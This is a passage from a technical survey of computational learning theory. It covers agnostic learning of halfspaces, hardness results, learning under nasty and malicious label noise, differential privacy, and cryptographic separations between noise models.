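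Other work has brought the constant multiplying opt down towards 1. In 2015, Daniely combined localisation with polynomial regression to obtain a *polynomial-time approximation scheme* for uniform inputs on the sphere. For any fixed γ > 0, such a scheme reaches an error of (1 + γ)opt + ε in polynomial time, though the exponent of n in the running time grows as γ shrinks. Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and colleagues gave the first proper scheme for halfspaces through the origin under Gaussian inputs.

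### A hardness result for halfspaces through the origin

Halfspaces through the origin are simpler than general ones, so they might have been easier to learn to within a small ε of opt. In April 2026 Huang and Juba showed that they are still hard. For any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error of

opt + 1/(log n)^(1/2+c)

under Gaussian inputs. The result assumes that Learning With Errors cannot be solved in time 2^(n^(1−a)) for any constant a > 0, which the lattice findings of November 2026 do not contradict. The factor in front of opt is exactly 1, so the theorem does not rule out an error of 2 opt, or of 1.01 opt.

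In the hard data, which come from Tiegel's reduction, the labels alternate in stripes perpendicular to a secret direction. An earlier proof found a slightly predictive halfspace by comparing two parallel boundaries, at least one of which missed the origin. Huang and Juba show directly that the halfspace through the origin in the secret direction predicts labels better than chance. On each side of its boundary, the nearest stripe agrees with the halfspace, the next disagrees, and so on. Because the bell curve is highest at the centre, each agreeing stripe contains slightly more probability than the disagreeing stripe beyond it. With stripes 0.1 wide and no other noise, the halfspace is right about 52% of the time. If the labels were random, every halfspace would be right half the time, so a learner that found this advantage could distinguish the two cases and thereby solve the underlying lattice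 problem.

On such data opt is close to 1/2, so the theorem doesn't conflict with localisation, which guarantees only a constant multiple of opt and so guarantees nothing when opt is 0.48. It doesn't conflict with polynomial regression either, because that takes polynomial time only when ε is fixed. The threshold 1/√(log n) shrinks very slowly, and for a million variables it is still about 0.27, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants. For smaller ε, Huang and Juba rule out running times with an exponent of nearly 1/(ε² log n), compared with 1/ε² for polynomial regression, so the remaining gap in the exponent is little more than a factor of log n.

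### Comparing with a rule that survives small errors

Bit strings are harder to handle than Gaussian inputs. Polynomial regression works if the bits are independent, or if the distribution stays the same when the bits are reordered, but few more general results were known. Without such structure, many inputs may lie right at a halfspace's boundary, and there may be no low-degree polynomial that approximates the jump in the halfspace's output there.

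Kou and Meka (2025), in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, compare the learner to a different benchmark, opt_σ, which is the lowest error that any halfspace achieves when each input bit flips independently with probability σ before the halfspace is applied. The learner receives unaltered inputs and must reach an error of at most opt_σ + ε.

For example, suppose candidates need at least 60 passes in 100 modules, and σ = 0.01. A candidate with exactly 60 passes drops below 60 about a third of the time, while one with 70 almost never does. So opt_σ is close to opt when most candidates are far from the boundary, but it can be much larger when most are right beside it, which makes the guarantee weak.

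The flips turn the sudden jump into a gradual slope that a polynomial can approximate. When a few weights dominate the total, the output depends on a few bits, and a low-degree polynomial can represent any function of those bits. Otherwise, the effect of the flips is approximately Gaussian, by a version of the central limit theorem, so the methods for Gaussian noise apply.

The theorem requires that, for some λ and some a > 0, every weighted total with squared weights summing to 1 exceeds s in size with probability at most 2e^(−(s/λ)^(1+a)), so the tails must fall off faster than exponentially. The number of examples the learner uses is n raised to a power polynomial in (λ/(σε))^((1+1/a)³), and its running time is polynomial in that number. Both are polynomial in n for fixed λ, a, σ and ε, but the power grows quickly as σ or ε shrinks.

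### When the adversary also changes inputs

Although polynomial regression tolerates any pattern of false labels, a single false input can ruin the fit. A degree-10 polynomial can reach 10²⁰ at a distance of 100 from the origin, so one fabricated data point there may influence the fit more than all the genuine data combined.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, clean the data before learning from it. Using a reference sample of clean, unlabelled inputs from D, their learner searches for a low-degree polynomial whose absolute value has a small average over that sample but too large a total over the received data. It deletes the received points where this polynomial is largest in absolute value, with a cut-off chosen to remove far more false points than genuine ones. It repeats this until no such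 polynomial remains, then runs polynomial regression on the remaining points.

Some false points remain after filtering, but their effect is limited. A polynomial p* that approximates a ±1 rule has a square close to 1, so p*² − 1 is small on average over D. The filter keeps this average small on the remaining data too, even though the learner does not have p*. Few remaining points can therefore have |p*(x)| above 2, and each of the others adds at most 3 to the total absolute error of p*.

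The theorem gives an error of 2η + ε against the target under nasty noise with a fixed budget. It requires a distribution under which low-degree polynomials rarely take extreme values, such as a Gaussian, a log-concave distribution, or independent bits. It also requires that every rule in the class can be approximated by a polynomial of degree k with an average squared gap of order ε⁴. For a halfspace under Gaussian inputs, this means a degree of order 1/ε⁸, so tolerating false inputs requires a degree that grows quickly as ε shrinks. For intersections of s halfspaces, the exponent of n is about (log s)/ε⁸. The previous method had an exponent of about s⁶/ε⁴ and an error of 4η + ε.

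Blanc's randomised hypotheses reach about η when the learner knows the distribution, but without a fast algorithm.

### Private learning at little extra cost

*Differential privacy* limits how much a learner's output can reveal about any one training example. If one example changes, the probability of each possible output may change only slightly. A parameter ε_DP sets the limit, and smaller values give stronger privacy. For halfspaces over continuous inputs, no distribution-free learner can satisfy this condition, even with clean labels and unlimited computing time, but a learner that knows the distribution can.

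In November 2026 Racca and colleagues gave the first efficient private learners for halfspaces with arbitrary labels. The first is a private form of polynomial regression. It shrinks unusually long lists of products so that no example has too much influence, adds randomness to the fitting step, and then picks a threshold at random in a way that favours low error. With Gaussian inputs it reaches an error of opt + ε, and up to logarithmic factors it needs

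N/ε² + N/(ε_DP × ε)

examples, where N = C(n + k, k) and k is of order 1/ε². The second term is the cost of privacy. At ε = 0.1 and ε_DP = 1 it is a tenth of the first term, and at ε_DP = 0.01 it is ten times as large. Whenever ε_DP is at least of order ε, privacy costs nothing beyond constants and logarithmic factors. This formula assumes that n is at least of order 1/ε⁵. In fewer dimensions, the second term grows by a factor of 1/√ε.

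A proper version uses the fitted polynomial to find a space of about 1/ε⁴ dimensions that contains a nearly optimal halfspace, then searches a grid in that space. This adds terms of order 1/ε⁶ and 1/(ε_DP × ε⁵) to the number of examples needed. A third learner has a weaker error guarantee, a constant times opt, plus ε, but needs only about n/ε² + n/(ε_DP × ε) examples.

### The results side by side

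The exponents below omit constants and logarithmic factors. "SQ" marks a lower bound for statistical-query learners, and a dash means the sources above give no bound for that case.

| Class | Inputs | Error | Running time | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, with or without privacy | Gaussian | opt + ε | n^(1/ε²) | n^(1/ε²) (SQ) |
| Halfspaces through the origin | Gaussian | opt + ε | n^(1/ε²) | Not polynomial at ε = 1/(log n)^(1/2+c), assuming LWE is hard |
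| Halfspaces through the origin | Isotropic log-concave | Order η | Polynomial in n and 1/ε | – |
| Degree-r polynomial threshold functions | Gaussian | opt + ε | n^(r²/ε²) | n^(r²/ε²) (SQ) |
| Intersections of s halfspaces | Gaussian | opt + ε | n^((log s)/ε²) | n^(√(log s)/ε) (SQ) |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | opt + ε | n^(√n/ε²) | – |
| Halfspaces | Bit strings with light tails | opt_σ + ε | n to a power polynomial in 1/(σε) | – |
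| Halfspaces, nasty noise | Gaussian | 2η + ε | n^(1/ε⁸) | – |

### If the inputs do not follow the assumed distribution

The argument for polynomial regression uses the distribution only to show that some polynomial p* is close to the best halfspace on average. If that claim is false, the error is still at most opt plus half the true average gap between the two, plus sampling error. If the real density is nowhere more than K times the assumed one, the average gap grows by at most a factor of K. A learner can compensate by aiming for a gap of ε/K, which raises the degree for a halfspace by a factor of K². Kalai and colleagues used the same comparison to extend their argument from one log-concave density to all of them.

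For other distributions, no fixed degree is enough. Suppose the weighted total takes the values ±1, ±1,000, ±1,000,000 and so on with equal probability. A polynomial of degree k can be close to +1 on the positive values and −1 on the negative ones at only about k/2 of these sizes, so the gap stays large if there are many more sizes than that. Localisation fails if, for example, a third of all inputs lie extremely close to the target's boundary, because a tiny rotation of the halfspace can then misclassify all of them, and a narrow band no longer has a small probability.

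The learner may not detect that the inputs violate its assumption. It can measure its disagreement rate on fresh examples, but a rate of 30% could mean that the labels are noisy or that the method has missed a much better halfspace. *Testable learning* addresses this problem by requiring the algorithm either to output a hypothesis with a certified, nearly optimal error or to report that the inputs violate its assumption. It may not report a violation when the assumption holds. Klivans and colleagues gave the first efficient testable learning algorithms for halfspaces, and for functions of several halfspaces, under any fixed log-concave distribution. Their algorithms must also accept inputs whose distribution is close to the assumed one.

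## Are the different kinds of adversarial noise equally hard for fast algorithms?

With unlimited computing time, agreement maximisation has at most about twice the error under nasty noise that it has under malicious noise. The gap might be larger for fast algorithms. Kearns and Li's rerunning method and a form of boosting by Rocco Servedio both tolerate malicious noise, but for years nobody extended either result to nasty noise.

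Blanc and colleagues found that the two kinds of noise are equally hard for fast algorithms if the learner must succeed for every input distribution. If it needs to succeed for only one, the nasty adversary can be stronger by any constant factor.

The distribution-free theorem starts from a fast learner with error ε under malicious noise at rate η. It produces a fast learner whose error under nasty noise at the same rate is at most about

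ε(1 − η) + η,

where "about" covers a factor of 1.01 or any other constant above 1. If ε is η/(1 − η), the best guarantee for fixed rules, the formula gives exactly 2η, which is the best guarantee for fixed rules under nasty noise. Blanc later proved that the extra error is unavoidable in general.

A nasty adversary has two advantages over a malicious one. It can remove genuine examples of its choice, and it sees the whole sample before acting. The proof handles these advantages separately, using an intermediate adversary that can remove and add examples but must commit to its plan before any data are drawn.

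### Removing examples changes the input distribution

Suppose exam marks are uniform between 0 and 100, the noise rate is 0.1, and the intermediate adversary replaces all examples with marks from 50 up to 60 with examples that have a mark of 77 and the label "fail". Then 90% of the examples the learner receives are genuine, with marks spread evenly over the remaining ranges, and 10% are fake.

If no candidate ever scored between 50 and 60, a malicious adversary could produce the same stream by supplying a fail at 77 whenever its coin flip allowed. A distribution-free learner must also handle that distribution of marks, so its error on the remaining ranges is at most ε. The learner may be wrong about everyone between 50 and 60, which adds 0.1, so its error on the original distribution is at most 0.9ε + 0.1.

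In general, removing a share η of the probability from a distribution D leaves another distribution D′, and the learner's error on D is at most (1 − η) times its error on D′, plus η. The learner needs no modification. This step fails for a learner designed for one distribution, which has no guarantee on D′.

### Seeing the sample before acting

Some algorithms are very sensitive to an adversary that sees the data. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* gives the example of an algorithm that checks whether the number of 1s in its sample is divisible by 100. If 1,037 of 2,000 candidates passed, an adversary that sees the sample can flip 37 labels to bring the count to 1,000. An adversary that must commit to its changes in advance has almost no influence over the last two digits of a random count.

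The remedy is to collect a larger sample and run the algorithm on a random part of it, which the adversary cannot predict. The same paper proved that this *subsampling* works for malicious noise and other noise that only adds examples. It showed that statistical-query learners are already about as robust without subsampling. Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant proved the general case in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*.

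One obstacle is that an adversary that sees the sample can create data that no single plan fixed in advance could produce. Suppose each label is "pass" or "fail" by a fair coin toss, and the adversary may change half of the labels. It can flip whichever label is rarer, so that the learner sees all passes half the time and all fails the other half. But an adversary that commits in advance could achieve the same effect by tossing a coin to choose between the plans "all passes" and "all fails". A learner that succeeds against every plan also succeeds against a random choice of plan. Blanc and Valiant prove that, after subsampling, every attack looks almost like such a random choice.

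For label noise, let the learner use s examples out of a corrupted sample of m. The proof imagines revealing k random examples from the corrupted sample:

- Once k is large, small groups of the other examples are almost independent, as if they came from a single source. The remaining dependence affects the outcome with probability of order s/√k at most.
- Revealing too much may leave a source that no committed adversary could afford to create. This adds at most order s√(k/m), because k labels carry little information about a much larger sample.

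Keeping both terms below γ requires k of order s²/γ² and m of order s²k/γ² = s⁴/γ⁴. For s = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, that is 10¹⁶ examples, ignoring constants. Because the bound is polynomial, it is enough to determine which classes fast algorithms can learn, but nobody could collect that many examples.

Under nasty noise, the adversary can replace an example with any other labelled example, not just flip its label. This extra freedom multiplies the sample size m by the square of the logarithm of the number of possible examples, which is about n² for strings of n bits. The theorem assumes a fixed budget of ηm changes, while the budget in ordinary nasty noise varies by about √m. The difference is harmless because the probability that a random subsample of s examples includes a change beyond the first ηm is at most of order s/√m.

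When the adversary can corrupt only labels, a fast learner with an error guarantee against the target under adversarial label noise can be converted into one with the same guarantee under nasty classification noise. The failure probability rises by only γ, and the sample size doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. The conversion also leaves the input distribution unchanged, so it works for fixed-distribution learners. For example, it lets the polynomial regression method for Gaussian inputs withstand an adversary that sees the sample before choosing which labels to flip.

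### When seeing the sample does help

Blanc and Valiant also show that some statistical tasks need a polynomially larger sample when the adversary sees the data. Suppose we want to estimate how many names are on a list by drawing names at random with replacement. Among 10,000 draws from a list of a million, about 50 pairs match, and we can estimate the length of the list from the number of matches. An adversary that sees the sample and may delete 10% of it can remove every repeat, so we can't tell whether the list has a million names or a billion. For a list of N names, the number of draws needed rises from order √N to order N, up to logarithmic factors.

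The size of the penalty depends on the task. For testing whether the mean of a Gaussian is zero, Clément Canonne and co-authors proved in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) that an adversary that sees the sample, even if it can only add examples, can force the tester to use more data than one that doesn't see it. They also found strong evidence that this difference disappears for fast algorithms. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that deciding between two known distributions requires comparable sample sizes against both kinds of adversary, after a slight change in the noise rate.

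The equivalence can fail completely when there are infinitely many possible inputs. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) studied learners that estimate an unknown distribution instead of a labelling rule. They found a class of distributions that is learnable when an adversary adds examples according to a plan made in advance, but not when it sees the sample first. This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant's theorem, because the sample size in that theorem can grow with the number of possible inputs. Fast learners read only a limited number of bits of each input, so they can distinguish only finitely many inputs.

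### Making failure unlikely

Subsampling needs a sample of order 1/γ⁴, so it takes many examples to reach a very small failure probability. With clean data, the usual alternative is to learn hypotheses from separate batches and test them on a further batch. Blanc and colleagues give an example where this fails under nasty noise.

Suppose a million candidates take an exam and either all pass or all fail. An input is normally a candidate's number. It can also be a list of numbers, but lists never occur naturally. Consider a learner that finds the majority label and, with 90% probability, predicts it for everyone. Otherwise, it predicts the majority label only for candidates on the first list in its batch and the opposite label for everyone else. Its expected error is about 0.1.

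The adversary sees all 10,000 examples and replaces some of them with a list of every candidate in the sample, correctly labelled. Nearly every batch then contains the list. A bad hypothesis is wrong on at least 99% of all candidates, but it is correct on every test example because all the test candidates are on the list, so testing cannot distinguish it from a good hypothesis. The final choice is therefore bad about 10% of the time, however many batches the learner uses.

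Blanc and colleagues solve the problem without the test. Their learner shuffles the examples, divides them into k batches and trains one hypothesis on each. For every prediction, it picks one of these hypotheses at random, so its error is the average of their errors. In the example above, its error is almost always close to 0.1, instead of occasionally being 0.99.

The adversary can still coordinate its changes across batches, so the hypotheses are not independent. But after shuffling, the batches' original contents are independent of one another, and so are their numbers of corrupted examples. The adversary controls only how the contents are paired with the numbers.

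Suppose the adversary could, with some small probability δ, push the average error well above the expected error of a single run. Conditional on its success, the original contents of a randomly chosen batch still follow nearly their usual distribution, with a difference of at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)), and so does the batch's number of corrupted examples. The adversary could therefore use the same attack against a single run and push that run's expected error above the guaranteed level, which is impossible.

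The full calculation shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average exceeds the guaranteed expected error by at most

√(4.5 ln(2/δ)/k).

To keep this excess below 0.05, the learner needs about 9,500 batches for a failure probability δ of 1% and about 26,100 for a δ of one in a million, because the number of batches grows only with log(1/δ). The output is a randomised hypothesis. Blanc and colleagues also give a conversion that preserves fixed rules, but its sample size is polynomial in 1/δ, and they leave open whether a fixed rule can achieve the logarithmic dependence.

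With amplification, the conversion from malicious to nasty noise extends both earlier methods. Rerunning a learner designed for clean data now tolerates nasty noise at a rate of the same order as for malicious noise. Kearns and Li's proof doesn't cover nasty noise, because a nasty adversary can remove a particular kind of example, so even a batch without fakes may not be an ordinary sample from D. Similarly, Servedio's boosting method now turns a learner that does slightly better than guessing under malicious noise into an accurate one under nasty noise.

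### A secret that survives erasures but not flips

For fixed-distribution learners, Blanc and colleagues assume that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. They then show that for any factor r, there is a class and a noise rate η for which, on uniform inputs, a fast algorithm learns the class with error of order η under malicious noise at rate η, but no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

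Each rule in the class hides a secret string of zeros and ones, called a codeword. The inputs fall into two parts:

- The key part consists of many equal blocks, one for each bit of the codeword. Every input in a block has that bit as its label.
- The value part has labels from a *pseudorandom function*. Anyone who knows its key can compute these labels quickly, but without the key, no fast algorithm can tell them from coin tosses. The key comes from the codeword.

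The codewords are chosen so that very few of their bits are 1. The table shows how each adversary can attack a short codeword. A question mark means that the learner can tell that someone has tampered with the block but not what the bit was.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After nasty noise | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
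| After malicious noise | 0 | 0 | **?** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **?** | 0 | 0 |

The nasty adversary relabels every example in the blocks whose bit is 1. The key part then looks the same for every codeword, so it contains no information about which one was used.

The malicious adversary cannot remove genuine examples, so it can only add examples with the wrong label until both labels are common in a block. Since the learner knows roughly how many genuine examples to expect, it treats such a block as erased. If the adversary erases only the ones, the learner can tell from the erasures where the ones were. To hide the codeword, the adversary must also erase many zeros.

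Suppose the key part holds 1% of all inputs and at most 0.1% of the bits in any codeword are 1. The nasty adversary needs to change only 0.001% of examples. A suitable code can withstand the erasure of any share of positions up to almost

0.001 log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.0114,

in the sense that a fast algorithm can list the few codewords that fit the remaining bits. A malicious adversary with a noise rate of 0.01% can erase only about 1% of the blocks, so the learner tolerates ten times as much malicious noise as the nasty adversary needs.

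The learner uses the value part to choose from the list. It derives a key from each candidate codeword and keeps the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A codeword that is mostly zeros is not random enough to serve as a key, so the construction uses an *extractor*, a function that turns the codeword and a short random seed into an almost uniformly random key. The seed is also part of the secret, but it has only on the order of log n bits, so the learner can try every seed.

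Under nasty noise, a fast learner's accuracy is at most 50.5%, from getting all of the key part right (1% of inputs) and half of the other inputs. The detailed proof makes the key part about half of all inputs, which would let a learner reach about 75% accuracy by predicting 0 throughout that part. Using a smaller key part, as in this example, restores the 51% limit without reducing the gap between the noise rates.

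Brute-force search still learns the class. The labels in the value part identify the key, and searching every codeword and seed finds a rule with error at most about 0.002%, twice the nasty noise rate. A polynomial-size sample is enough, but the number of codewords to search is exponential in n.

The example doesn't contradict the distribution-free theorem. If all the probability lies on the value part, no fast algorithm can learn the class even from clean data, so the theorem's assumption fails.

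The gap can reach any factor, but it grows only with the logarithm of how rare 1s are in the codewords. A factor of 100 requires codewords in which about one bit in 5 × 10²⁹ is a 1, and the noise rates are correspondingly tiny.

### Learners that ignore contradictory examples

The learner in that construction treats a contradiction as evidence of tampering. Many simpler learners are unaffected if the sample gains two copies of the same input with opposite labels. Examples are agreement maximisation and the halfspace method that averages the vectors yx, where the two copies cancel out.

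For learners of this kind, Blanc and colleagues proved that the gap is at most about a factor of two, even for a fixed distribution. If a fast learner of this kind succeeds under malicious noise at rate η, then for any constant c < 1/2, some fast learner achieves nearly the same error and confidence under nasty noise at rate cη.

The proof shows how a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one. In the earlier sample of ten marks, the nasty adversary replaced the passes at 53 and 72 with two fails at 77. A malicious adversary can get the same result by adding four examples to the genuine ones: fails at 53 and 72, which cancel the genuine passes, and two fails at 77. Each replacement takes two fake examples instead of one. To do this, the malicious adversary has to see the sample before acting, but subsampling makes that advantage harmless.

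The factor of two is the best possible if one-way functions exist. To prove this, Blanc and colleagues again store a key in a code, but this time the key can be recovered even when nearly half of the bits are wrong. If the malicious noise rate is 1%, for example, the key part can hold 1.1% of all inputs. A nasty adversary can erase the whole key by changing half of the examples in each block to contradict the other half, which requires a noise rate of only about 0.55%.

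A learner that ignores contradictions can still recover the key under 1% malicious noise by choosing each bit at random, with probabilities that depend on how far one label outnumbers the other in that bit's block. Taking a majority vote in each block would fail, because 101 fakes would outvote 100 genuine examples, and the adversary could corrupt about 90% of the bits. With the random choice, 101 fakes make the bit wrong only about half the time, and the adversary needs 200 to be sure of reversing it. On average, the adversary can then corrupt only about 46% of the bits, few enough for a fast algorithm to produce a short list of possible keys and test them on the value part.

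These separations rely on classes built to prove them. Blanc and colleagues ask whether there is any natural class for which learners that ignore contradictory examples do worse than those that use them.
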